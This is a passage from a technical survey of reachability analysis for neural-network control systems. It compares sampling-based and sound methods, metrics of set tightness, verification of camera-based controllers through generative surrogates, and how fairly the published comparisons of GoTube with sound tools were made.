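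| Sound methods only | Affine plants without a neural controller | up to a billion, according to the paper's title | no published statistical attempt at this size is known |

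## How tight the computed sets are

A method can handle a plant with many state variables and still return a set too large to prove anything. The acceptable excess depends on the specification. In CartPole, an excess of 0.01 rad is ten times the permitted deviation, while the airplane's angles may range over ±1. Researchers measure the excess in several ways, and the same set can look perfectly tight by one measure but too loose to be useful by another.

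### Volume, width and distance

The volume ratio compares the computed set Ω with a reference set R:

volume ratio = vol(Ω) / vol(R).

Gruenbacher and colleagues used volume to compare GoTube's tubes with those of three other tools, LRT-NG, Flow* and CAPD. The same excess width increases volume more in higher dimensions. A set that is 10% too wide in every direction has 1.21 times the correct volume in two dimensions and 3.1 times in twelve. Enlarging a ball's radius by GoTube's factor μ = 1.5 multiplies its volume by 2.25 in two dimensions and by 130 in twelve. Taking the d-th root of the volume ratio, where d is the number of dimensions, gives an average excess per direction that can be compared across plants of different dimensions.

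The interval width per state is the range the set allows for one variable, such as the pendulum's angle. It suits specifications that limit each variable separately, but does not show how the variables are related.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets are at their worst point:

d(A, B) = max( largest distance from a point of A to B, largest distance from a point of B to A ).

If A is the computed set and B the true one, the first term measures how far A extends beyond B, and the second measures how far B extends beyond A. The distance is the larger of the two, so it doesn't show whether A contains B or misses part of it. For example, if the true set is [0, 1], the computed sets [−0.01, 1.01] and [0.01, 0.99] are both at distance 0.01 from it, but only the first contains it.

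For methods that return convex sets, error is often measured as the distance to the convex hull of the reachable set instead of the set itself. This measure leaves out any excess from filling in a curved set. For example, if the reachable set is a semicircular arc of radius 1, its hull is a half-disc. The half-disc has no error by this measure, although it contains the arc's center, which is at distance 1 from every reachable state.

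### The reference set

The exact reachable set of a nonlinear loop is usually unknown, so papers often compare computed sets against a dense simulation. Lew and colleagues use the unpadded hull of a million simulated end states as the reference. This hull lies inside the true one, so a sound enclosure looks slightly looser than it is.

In two dimensions the effect is negligible. If the reachable set is a square with sides of 1 and the end states are uniformly distributed, the hull of a million samples typically stops about 0.001 short of a corner. In a twelve-dimensional cube with sides of 1, it typically stops at least 0.48 short. A simulated hull is therefore a poor reference for the quadrotor's full state, although it may still work for two or three variables at a time.

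A smaller set is not necessarily better, so comparing sizes makes sense only between sets with the same guarantee, or at least the same measured coverage. An unpadded hull of samples, for example, never extends beyond the true hull, so its volume ratio never exceeds 1. Using fewer samples usually makes it smaller, and the hull of a single trajectory's end state has no volume.

### Hulls, balls and a sound method on one loop

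Lew and colleagues compared four methods on the linear plant with a small ReLU controller that they also used for their sample-count example. The trajectories run for up to nine steps. The methods were

- their padded convex hull,
- a ball around the samples, as a simplified version of GoTube,
- a kernel method, which learns a function of the state from the samples and takes the region where it exceeds a threshold,
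- ReachLP, a sound method that bounds the network and uses linear programming to place the faces of the enclosure.

Each sampling method used 1,000 trajectories for the plotted sets. To test accuracy, Lew and colleagues estimated the reachable set after four steps, repeated the sampling 100 times and averaged the Hausdorff distances to the reference.

The hull was the most accurate, and its advantage grew with the number of samples. It took about as long to compute as the ball, and both were much faster than the other two methods. ReachLP gave looser sets even when it used polytopes with eight faces. Splitting the initial square into 16 pieces tightened the sets but took more time. ReachLP's excess also grew from step to step, which did not happen with the sampling methods.

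Lew and colleagues set the margin to zero for this test, so they measured the accuracy of the hull without padding. An unpadded hull can only miss states, while ReachLP's set can only include extra ones, and the Hausdorff distance treats both errors alike. The guarantee applies to the padded hull, which can extend beyond the true hull by up to the margin of 0.02, or 4% of the initial square's side. That excess is small, so the padded hull is probably still more accurate than ReachLP's set on this problem.

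The ball's disadvantage is partly geometric, since even the smallest circle around a square has 57% more area than the square. The simplified GoTube in this test omits the factor μ, and including it would enlarge the ball further.

A second experiment varied how the samples were distributed. The initial set was a disc, and the map stretched it by a factor L in one direction. With 1,000 samples, the hull's error was smaller when more of them started near the edge of the disc, and larger when L was larger.

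### Random disturbances stop short of the boundary

Independent random disturbances mostly cancel out, as in the earlier 20-step example, so simulated trajectories stop short of the boundary. The shortfall also depends on how often the simulator draws a new disturbance.

For example, a state that starts at 0 and moves for one second at any velocity between −1 and 1 has the reachable set [−1, 1]. A simulator runs 1,000 trajectories, drawing a new velocity independently and uniformly from that range at regular intervals. The table shows how far the farthest trajectory typically gets in one direction.

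| Draws per second | Farthest of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

A finer simulation of the same system therefore gives a worse estimate of its reachable set. More runs help very little, because with 16 draws only about one run in 700 trillion ends above 0.9.

Drawing only the extreme speeds, −1 and 1, raises the first figure to about 0.75 and the last to about 0.10. Lew and Pavone suggest sampling additive disturbances mostly near their extremes. They also use gradients to choose samples that make the hull converge faster.

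Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, replace the random disturbances with calculated ones:

1. Choose a direction, and start from the point of the initial set that lies farthest in that direction.
2. Simulate the state together with a second vector p, which begins as the chosen direction and turns as the dynamics turn and stretch small deviations.
3. At each moment, apply the permitted disturbance that pushes the state farthest along p.
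4. Repeat this for many directions and take the convex hull of the resulting states.

They prove that the trajectories from all possible directions have the same hull as the full reachable set. The one-variable example has only two directions. The method gives speeds of −1 and 1 throughout, so two runs recover [−1, 1] exactly.

The test loop had two state variables and a neural controller, and was simulated for four seconds in steps of 0.25 s. For each trajectory, random sampling draws 34 numbers, two for the start and 32 for the disturbances, while the directed method chooses only a point on a circle. With the same number of trajectories, the directed method's estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than random sampling's, and it reached a given accuracy orders of magnitude faster. ReachLP greatly overestimated the reachable set and failed to capture the loop's stability, even though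 it started from smaller sets of initial states and disturbances than the other two methods.

The reference in this test is the directed method itself, run with 10,000 directions. To check the method, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone simulated 100,000 trajectories with random disturbances, and all of them stayed inside the hull computed from 1,000 directions. This is weak evidence because random trajectories rarely come near the boundary, so the justification for the reference depends on the proof.

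In a spacecraft example with three angular velocities, a bound based on a Lipschitz constant took 35 microseconds, random sampling took 150 and the directed method took 350. The Lipschitz bound gave much looser sets than the directed method, and random sampling gave sets that were clearly too small. A planner that used the loose sets would have rejected a control sequence that was safe according to the tighter sets.

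The directed method needs a smooth model with known derivatives, so the neural controller in the test used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. The basic version also requires disturbances that can push the state in every direction, although an approximate version relaxes this. With finitely many directions, the computed hull is slightly smaller than the true one. For a disc of radius 1, a thousand evenly spaced directions leave a gap of at most 0.000005. For a ball of radius 1, the 50 directions in the spacecraft example would leave a gap of up to about 0.125. The number of directions needed for a fixed gap grows exponentially with dimension.

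### Intervals from Lipschitz bounds

Sampling can also be deterministic. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool that computes an interval for each state variable at a chosen time. It finds each end of the interval by optimising over the initial states, using earlier simulation results to choose the next simulation.

Suppose one initial variable ranges over [0, 1] and φ is the final value of some state variable. If φ has Lipschitz constant l and the tool has simulated the two ends a and b of a piece, then φ cannot fall below

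(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − l(b − a)/2

anywhere between them. With l = 2 and φ(0) = φ(1) = 1, this lower limit is 0. The tool then simulates the midpoint, where the limit would be attained. If it finds φ(0.5) = 0.6, the limit for each half becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The minimum now lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the tool continues to divide the most promising piece until the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

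The user sets the tightness in advance. The computed sets do not become looser over time, because DeepNNC treats each time point as a separate problem that starts from the initial states. Zhang and colleagues report greater accuracy than existing tools and average speed-ups of 768 times over ReachNN*, 37 times over Sherlock and 56 times over Verisig 2.0. All three of these tools enclose the loop with Taylor models.

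The result depends on the Lipschitz constants. Zhang and colleagues prove that a constant exists for any loop whose plant and network have one. Their bound for a control period of length Δ is

(1 + L_u L_n Δ) · exp(L_x Δ),

where L_u and L_x limit the plant's sensitivity to the control input and the state, and L_n is the network's constant. For the pendulum, L_u = 8 and L_x = 2. If the network had L_n = 1, the bound would be 1.55 per period and about 6,200 over the pendulum's 20 periods. It ignores the controller's stabilising effect, so it would be far too large to be practical.

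DeepNNC therefore estimates local constants for the pieces. If an estimate is too low, the computed interval can leave out reachable states. GoTube's stretching factors have the same weakness, although Zhang and colleagues present DeepNNC's analysis as sound. Their definition of a reachable set also accepts an interval whose ends fall short of the true extremes by up to the tolerance.

With several uncertain variables, DeepNNC nests its searches, so each evaluation in an outer search requires a complete inner search. If one search took 20 simulations, two variables would require 400, six would require 64 million and twelve about 4 × 10¹⁵. The errors of the nested searches also add up, so a tolerance of 0.01 at each level can mean an error of 0.06 with six variables. DeepNNC's speed advantage should therefore be largest when few initial variables are uncertain.

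### More simulations for a tighter set

Methods that guarantee only coverage can use extra simulations to make the set smaller without weakening the guarantee. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* compares three of them: conformal prediction, scenario optimisation with discarded samples, and the holdout test. For a set of fixed shape, the first two remain equivalent when they discard samples, because both leave out the largest few scores and use the largest remaining one as the threshold. The holdout test, however, does not change the set, so extra simulations cannot tighten it.

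If the user decides in advance to leave out k of M scores, the probability that coverage falls below 1 − ε is at most

the sum over i from 0 to k of C(M, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(M−i),

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i scores out of M. For k = 0, this is the (1 − ε)^M of the holdout test without failures. With more trajectories, k can grow while the sum stays below β.

The table applies the formula with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. The last column assumes that the score is the absolute value of a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, a margin with exactly 99% coverage would be 2.58σ.

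| Trajectories | Scores left out | Average coverage | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 0 | 99.93% | 3.38σ |
| 2,530 | 5 | 99.76% | 3.04σ |
| 10,000 | 55 | 99.44% | 2.77σ |
| 100,000 | about 850 | 99.15% | 2.63σ |

With the minimum number of trajectories, the margin is 31% wider than necessary, because the method must use the worst score among them. The excess falls to 8% with 10,000 trajectories and 2% with 100,000. An excess of 31% in each direction of a twelve-dimensional set would multiply its volume by 26, so extra simulations can be worthwhile even when the guarantee does not require them. They help more if rare errors are much larger than they would be under a normal distribution.

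The user must fix k before seeing the scores. A conformal bound that adapts to the number of violations must hold for every possible number at once, and the paper shows that this makes it weaker than the holdout bound. With 1,375 trajectories and no violations, the holdout test gives ε = 1.00% and the conformal bound gives 1.52%.

Scenario optimisation can also adjust the shape of the set, but it can then discard fewer trajectories. Under the explicit formula in the paper, a twelve-dimensional box can discard 389 of 100,000 trajectories, and none of 10,000. If only the size is adjustable, the set can discard 833 of 100,000. The box may still be tighter, because its faces can move independently to fit the data.

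### A reachable set along a diagonal

Extra simulations cannot remove the excess that comes from an unsuitable shape. To extend the earlier example of boxes around a diagonal to d dimensions, suppose all state variables rise and fall together, so the reachable set is a thin cylinder of radius 0.1 around the line from (−1, …, −1) to (1, …, 1). An upright box can enclose it, and so can an oriented box whose long side lies along the diagonal.

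The cylinder is 2√d long. An oriented box therefore needs one side of that length and d − 1 sides of 0.2:

oriented volume = 2√d × 0.2^(d−1).

An upright box has to cover the full range of every variable, which gives

upright volume = (2 + 0.2√(1 − 1/d))^d.

The first two columns of results divide these volumes by that of the cylinder. The last two give the Hausdorff distance to it.

| Dimensions | Volume ratio, oriented | Volume ratio, upright | Distance, oriented | Distance, upright |
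|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 420,000 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 1,090 | 9.4 × 10¹³ | 0.23 | 3.7 |

Both boxes contain the whole cylinder, so both pass the same holdout test with 1,375 trajectories in any number of dimensions. Tightness, however, does depend on dimension. In twelve dimensions, the upright box has about 86 billion times the volume of the oriented one.

Measured by interval width, however, the upright box is perfect, because it allows each variable exactly its true range. Its enormous volume does no harm when a specification limits each variable separately.

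The looseness of a box matters when the specification relates variables to each other, as the docking benchmark does with speed and distance. In the cylinder, two variables never differ by more than 0.14. The twelve-dimensional axis-aligned box allows a difference of 2.2, so it is too loose to prove that the difference stays within 0.5, although the true set meets that limit.

An oriented box must be aligned in the right direction to fit tightly. A method can estimate this direction from training trajectories, as Hashemi and colleagues do with principal component analysis. A poor estimate makes the box looser but does not reduce coverage, as long as the calibration uses fresh data. Even the correct direction helps little if the reachable set bends. For example, the smallest box around a full circle is a square of the same size in every orientation.

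## Controllers that see through a camera

None of the competition benchmarks has an image input. Their largest controller takes only 12 numbers as input, whereas a camera-based controller takes hundreds or thousands of pixels.

The number of pixels is one difficulty. Halving each pixel's range would produce 2¹²⁸ pieces for an image of only 8 × 16 pixels. The greater obstacle is that no equation gives the image from the state. To bound the controller's output, a sound tool needs the set of all images that the camera could take from the states in its enclosure, and this set also depends on lighting, weather and whatever else is in view. A box around the pixel values would contain pictures of pure noise, for which the controller could output almost anything. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a specification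 about "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which people understand but nobody knows how to write as a mathematical set.

Simulation does not need this set, because a simulator draws one image at a time. Sound tools need a substitute for the camera, or at least a bound on the errors it causes.

### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates the images. The system is an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s, and its state variables are the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A separate network estimates both from an image taken by a camera on the wing, and the steering angle is computed from these estimates as −0.74p − 0.44θ. The camera images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and are reduced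 to 8 × 16 grey pixels.

The substitute is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network is trained to generate images and a second to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's state and two latent variables, which are numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs and the 128 pixels as an internal layer. Existing tools for state-based controllers can then analyse the loop.

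Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over all latent values and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, the computed set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The analysis is inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point away from the centre.

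This guarantee covers every image the generator can produce, but no others. To see how well the generator represents the camera, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black.

They also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced artefacts near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent square and left fewer images for the proof to cover. They report that the narrower range did not significantly worsen the distances.

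### Composition and unrolling

Cai and colleagues identified two reasons why this method overestimates the reachable set. First, it computes an interval for the steering angle and combines the extremes of that interval with those of the state, which loses the link between state and control. Second, after every step it enlarges the computed set to include all of every grid cell that the set touches.

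They address the lost link with composition, which means analysing the generator, controller and plant as one function. To round less often, they use unrolling, which chains several control periods together before returning to the grid. From one starting cell in the taxiing problem, the original method reaches 55 cells after two steps. Composition reduces this to 40, and unrolling two steps reduces it to 25. For the full set of starts, the final set shrinks from 661 cells to 240. However, unrolling lengthens the whole analysis from 51 hours with one step at a time to 3,955 hours with two, counted as time on a single machine.

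Cai and colleagues also analysed an emergency braking system, in which a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The states are the car's distance from that vehicle and its speed. The controller estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image but receives the true speed. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

When the controller acts 20 times per second, composition alone could not prove any cell safe, even where the car is almost 60 m from the obstacle and hardly moving. Each cell is 0.6 m wide, and in the slowest row the car travels at most 0.015 m in one control period. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the method adds the whole cell. The computed set therefore advances 0.6 m per period, as if the car were travelling at 12 m/s, until it reaches the obstacle.

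Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Random simulations found violations in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. At 10 Hz, the controller was unsafe in slightly more cells, but only 740 remained undecided, because the method rounds half as often over the same time. The three-step analysis at 10 Hz took 374 GPU-hours with grey images and 3,609 with colour images and a larger network that uses attention layers.

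### Latent variables and physical conditions

The range chosen for the latent variables determines how much variation a proof covers. The braking generator has four latent variables. Cai and colleagues list a standard normal distribution as the source of all four, but restrict each one to ±0.01 for verification. A standard normal variable has a 0.8% chance of falling in that range, and four independent ones have about a four in a billion chance of all falling in it. The proof therefore covers little more than one image for each distance.

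In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object to latent variables for the opposite reason. They argue that the variables have no physical meaning, so users have to choose wide bounds that include images the camera would never take. The bounds can also be very narrow, as in the braking benchmark. In either case, it is unclear which lighting or weather conditions a given range represents.

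Their alternative is a network that produces exactly one image for each state, such as a 96 × 96 greyscale image. They train it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller, and penalise it if the controller would respond differently to the generated image than to the real one. With this network, their bounds on how well the system meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

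They also tested a version of CartPole with four states and an image-based controller. When a cell is too large to decide, their method splits it along the state variable that most changes the controller's commands. With a fixed amount of computation, this left 8.2% of the initial set undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved cells along every dimension. These results cannot be compared with those for the competition's CartPole, whose controller reads the state directly. The results also do not cover changes in lighting, because the substitute camera does not simulate them.

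In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so the range of latent values corresponds to a stated range of conditions. They call the image generator a world model. For the braking system, it has about 30,000 parameters and trains in under a minute.

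They also developed a stronger verification procedure that first searches each cell for violations. If it finds none, it encloses the states reachable forwards in time, splitting the problem where necessary. For cells that remain undecided, it works backwards from the collision to enclose the states that could lead to it, then checks whether these overlap with the forward reachable states. On the grey braking benchmark with Cai and colleagues' generator at 20 Hz, the procedure settled all 10,000 cells in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding violations in the other 3,464.

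On the colour version with their own world model, they settled 8,175 of the 10,000 cells in 550 GPU-hours and had not yet analysed 1,822 of the rest. This result uses a convolutional perception network instead of the benchmark's original network with attention layers. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

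Most of these systems have only two state variables. Computing 10,000 cells takes 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 0.1 GPU-hours per cell. At the same rate, a four-dimensional grid with 100 cells per dimension would have 100 million cells and take about 1,200 GPU-years.

### Bounding the perception error

If a network first estimates the state from the image, a tool can leave out the image and reason only about the estimation error. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, write the estimate as

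y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the quantity that the network should estimate and v is its error. They bound v with conformal prediction and give the bound to Verisig, a sound tool, which allows for every error within it.

Their test system is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. It has two states, position and velocity, and runs for 90 steps. A network estimates the position from a grey image of 400 × 600 pixels, and the controller receives the true velocity. The bound depends on position, because the network is more accurate in some parts of the valley than in others. The method has four steps:

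1. Simulate complete runs with the camera and controller in the loop, and record the true positions and the estimates.
2. Divide the range of positions into regions, using some of the runs.
3. In each region, score each of the other runs by its largest error there, and set the region's error bound from the sorted scores.
4. Compute reachable sets with Verisig, using the error bound of whichever region the car is in.

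With M regions and an overall error allowance of 5%, each region gets 5%/M. For the bounds to exist, seven regions require at least 139 calibration runs, compared with 1,799 for a separate bound at each of the 90 time steps.

The earlier one-variable plant shows why regional bounds help. Suppose the controller sets u = −(x + v), so that after half a second the state is 0.5x − 0.5v. If the error v can be as large as 0.2 everywhere, the reachable set never becomes narrower than ±0.2. If the error is at most 0.02 whenever x is within ±0.3, the set eventually shrinks to ±0.02, because every trajectory enters the accurate region and stays there.

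Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs and used half of them for testing. With seven regions, the widest computed set was 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose error bounds vary with time instead of position. The average computing time per small piece of the initial set rose from 1,044 to 5,249 seconds, partly because Verisig has to follow a separate branch for each region when a set overlaps several.

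A new run is guaranteed to stay inside the computed sets with probability at least 95%. This guarantee depends on the distribution of starting states and images in the calibration runs. Waite and colleagues blurred the images in these runs, although they had trained the perception network without blur. The guarantee therefore covers images blurred in this way but does not automatically extend to fog or glare.

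The coverage guarantee also depends on the distribution of starts. The calibration runs started between −0.55 and −0.45, but the published set sizes and times are for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. In the worst case, the 5% of runs that exceed the error bounds could all start in this fifth, where they would make up a quarter of the runs. The calibration therefore guarantees only 75% coverage for these starts alone.

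The calibration runs also record the true states, so one could calibrate a tube around the states directly and make the same 95% claim without Verisig. Waite and colleagues argue that such a tube would be too loose because it ignores the known dynamics, but their experiment compares only different ways of bounding the perception error. Another advantage of bounding that error separately is that Verisig's analysis covers every starting state and every sequence of errors within the bounds, so the computed sets would become sound without any change if engineers could prove the bounds by other means.

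*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by letting the error allowance differ between regions and merging similar branches. On Mountain Car, the total width over all time steps is 21% smaller in its best result than in the best result with time-based bounds. It took 256 hours instead of 48, and both figures are probably totals over 200 pieces analysed in parallel.

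Another test used a model racing car with four states over 50 steps, but the car has a laser scanner with 21 readings instead of a camera. Set size improved by only about 0.5%, and the verified distance from the walls increased from 20 to 21 cm.

### Simulating the whole loop

A holdout test treats the camera, controller and plant as one black box, so the number of runs it needs does not depend on the number of pixels. The test half of the Mountain Car data serves as a holdout test. In the extension's best result, 95.2% of the 2,000 test runs stayed within the error bounds, which supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that at least about 94% of new runs from the same simulator would too.

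The braking benchmark allows a more direct comparison with a sound analysis. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and found no violation in 6,537 cells. If the draws were independent and a total error probability of 1% is divided equally among these cells, the holdout formula supports a safety level of at least 99.73% in each, under the distribution used for the simulations.

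Akinwande and colleagues later showed that 6,536 of these cells are entirely safe and found a violation in another by sampling more densely in simulation. As with the old pendulum benchmark, the sound claim is false for that cell, but the coverage claim may still be true.

Researchers also use simulation to look for failures without bounding how common they are. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) combines simulated images with a numerical computation of the backward reachable tube, here the states that lead to failure. This avoids searching directly through all possible images. Geng, Waite and colleagues point out that the method uses a hand-chosen noise bound, so it gives no formal safety guarantee.

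### Surrogates and real cameras

Sound methods have handled image-based controllers since at least 2021, but only by using a substitute for the camera. The table lists the main results. GPU-hours from different groups are not directly comparable because the hardware differs or is not stated.

| System | Image | Plant states | Computing time | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, original method | 8 × 16, grey | 2 | not stated | every image from the generator |
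| Taxiing, two-step unrolling | 8 × 16, grey | 2 | 3,955 h | every image from the generator |
| Braking at 10 Hz, three-step unrolling | 32 × 32, grey | 2 | 374 GPU-hours | every image from the generator |
| Braking at 20 Hz, all cells settled | 32 × 32, grey | 2 | 1,043 GPU-hours | every image from the generator |
| Braking at 20 Hz, 82% of cells settled | 32 × 32, colour | 2 | 550 GPU-hours | every image from the world model |
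| CartPole, 92% of the initial set settled | grey, e.g. 96 × 96 | 4 | fixed budget | one image per state |
| Mountain Car, regional error bounds | 400 × 600, grey | 2 | 256 h | 95% of runs like those used for calibration |

To be sound for a real camera, a proof must cover every image that the camera can take. Let C(x) be the set of those images in state x, and G(x) the set that the substitute can produce. The proof carries over if

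C(x) ⊆ G(x) for every state x in the computed tube.

It is also enough to meet the weaker condition that every command the controller would give for an image in C(x) also occurs for some image in G(x). None of the studies of generators and world models proves either condition. They measure how close the generated images or the resulting commands are to the real ones on a sample, which cannot rule out a rare image that causes a wrong command.

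The generator in the fully settled braking benchmark does not reproduce the camera's images very closely, even on average. Akinwande and colleagues measured its structural similarity to new images at 0.449, where 1 means identical. It reproduces the overall brightness of the scene but loses most of its structure. Their world model for the colour version scores 0.823, so its proofs are more informative about the camera, but the researchers state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera.

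The proof could cover more images by including every image within some distance r of a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with such perturbations in future work. The proof would then also need to show that real images always lie within r of a generated image. A test on fresh images could support this only statistically, so the result would be a mixed guarantee like the one for Mountain Car.

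Geometric camera models come closer to satisfying the condition, because they calculate the image from the positions of objects. In the simplest one, the pinhole model, a point at distance Z ahead and X to the side appears

f · X/Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 100 and a point on the runway's edge is 10 m to the side and between 40 and 50 m ahead. The point then appears between 20 and 25 pixels from the centre. A sound tool can let the pixels in that band take any shade between runway and grass, and keep the others within their known ranges.

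The resulting proof is sound for the real camera if the runway has the assumed shape and its shades stay within the assumed limits. Shadows, reflections and dirt on the lens would each need their own limits. Every sound tool depends on similar assumptions about the plant's equations, but assumptions about a scene are much harder to justify for a street than for a runway. Geng, Li and colleagues report that geometric bounds work well for landing and lane keeping but poorly in less structured scenes. Cai and colleagues also consider them unsuitable for complex scenarios.

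Statistical methods have not solved this problem either. All the camera experiments described here used simulated images, so their statistical guarantees apply only to simulated runs.

A holdout test on a real vehicle would require real runs instead of a camera model. For the taxiing aircraft, 1,375 runs of 16 seconds each would take about six hours, not counting the time to reposition the aircraft. If all of them succeeded, they would support a 99% success rate with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, but only for the mix of runways, weather and times of day in those runs. The same test of emergency braking would be much harder to arrange, because every failure is a collision.

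## How fair the published comparisons are

In their 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues question whether it is fair to compare GoTube with the four sound tools, because GoTube's guarantee is weaker. Its verdicts hold only up to a chosen confidence level, which was 90%. Teams in the competition also sometimes analysed different problems under the same name or differed in what computation they counted, and not all of these mismatches favour GoTube.

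### Checking GoTube's verdicts

At 90% confidence, a tube may miss reachable states with a probability of up to 0.1. GoTube's results table marks 17 rows as verified. If every run failed at the permitted rate, then on average

17 × 0.1 = 1.7

of these tubes would be faulty. If the runs were also independent, the chance that all 17 tubes were good would be only about 17%.

The expected number of false verdicts is lower than 1.7. Only 16 of the 17 rows are verdicts on a specification, because GoTube did not check the safety property for the full docking set. Also, a tube that misses some trajectories makes a "verified" verdict false only if the system violates its specification.

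The table compares GoTube's 17 rows with the sound tools' results from 2024 to 2026. It leaves out immrax, which analysed different loops.

| GoTube's "verified" rows | Rows | Sound proofs of the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, single pendulum, TORA with three controllers, navigation with the robust controller | 6 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV |
| VerticalCAS, middle acceleration, climb rates −19.5 and −22.5 | 2 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV |
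| VerticalCAS, worst acceleration, climb rate −19.5 | 1 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, NNV |
| Unicycle, attitude control | 2 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor, navigation with the standard controller | 2 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| CartPole | 1 | none, though CORA proved a smaller initial set |
| Docking, half the initial set | 1 | none, though JuliaReach proved a set that probably contains GoTube's |
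| Docking, full initial set, trajectories only | 1 | no safety verdict to confirm |

At least two sound tools have therefore confirmed each of 14 verdicts. The verdict on the smaller docking set is probably correct too. If GoTube's developers created that set by halving each range around its centre, the verdict follows from JuliaReach's proof.

The CartPole verdict is the only one that rests mainly on GoTube. CORA's proof covers just the middle of the initial set. CROWN-Reach also searches for violations by simulation. It returned "unknown" rather than "falsified" for the full set in all three years, so it apparently found none. This is weak evidence that GoTube's verdict is correct, since a simulation search can miss a small unsafe region.

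The 14 confirmations are weak evidence of how often GoTube errs, because all 14 systems are safe and GoTube could not have produced a false "verified" on any of them, however poor its tubes were. That error is possible only on unsafe systems. GoTube falsified all seven of those, but a tool that wrongly verified one unsafe system in ten would still get all seven right 48% of the time. At 95% confidence, seven correct results only rule out error rates above about 35%.

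The unsafe systems were also easy to recognise. Five of the seven are VerticalCAS instances, and CROWN-Reach found a violation in each by random simulation in at most 0.04 s. A harder test would have an unsafe region that few samples reach. The old pendulum benchmark had an unsafe corner, but the organisers removed it the year GoTube joined.

### The price of higher confidence

GoTube's developers could probably answer the organisers' objection at little cost. In Lew and colleagues' covering bound, a confidence of 1 − γ requires

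M = ln(D/γ) / (−ln(1 − Λ))

simulations, so M grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ. With the values from their two-dimensional example, D = 101 and Λ = 0.01, the counts are

- 689 simulations for 90% confidence,
- 918 for 99%,
- 1,834 for 99.9999%.

A user who wants all 16 verdicts to be right with 90% confidence can divide the allowed error probability of 0.1 equally among them. Each verdict then needs 965 simulations, 40% more than before.

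GoTube uses a different bound, but if its sample count grows similarly with confidence, a run at 99.9999% would take about 2.7 times as long as one at 90%. The quadrotor run would then take 21 s instead of 7.9 s, still less than CORA's 33 s in 2026. The low confidence level therefore probably explains only a small part of GoTube's speed advantage.

At a higher confidence level, GoTube would still depend on estimated stretching factors. This dependence is a more serious difference from a sound proof than the 90% confidence setting.

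### Different problems under one name

GoTube computes its sets only at chosen time steps. That is enough for VerticalCAS, which runs in discrete time, and for the unicycle and two of the TORA instances, where the system only has to reach a goal region at some moment. It is not enough for the other ten safety verdicts, which concern every moment in an interval.

In the navigation benchmark, for example, the robot has to travel at least 3.7 m around the obstacle in 6 s, or about 12 cm per control period on average. If its path clips a corner of the obstacle, the robot could be up to 6 cm inside between two time steps but outside at both. Sound tools, which also cover the times between steps, have ruled out such violations for both navigation controllers and for six more of the ten verdicts.

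The gap matters more for CartPole, which no sound tool has confirmed. If the network's command stays between −1 and 1, it can accelerate the pole by about 6.2 rad/s². Over a control period of 0.02 s, the angle can then depart from a straight line between its end points by up to

6.2 × 0.02² / 8 = 0.0003 rad,

or almost a third of the permitted 0.001 rad. The real departure is probably much smaller, because the controller should need only gentle commands once the pole is balanced. But if GoTube's time steps match the control periods, its tube does not exclude a brief violation between them.

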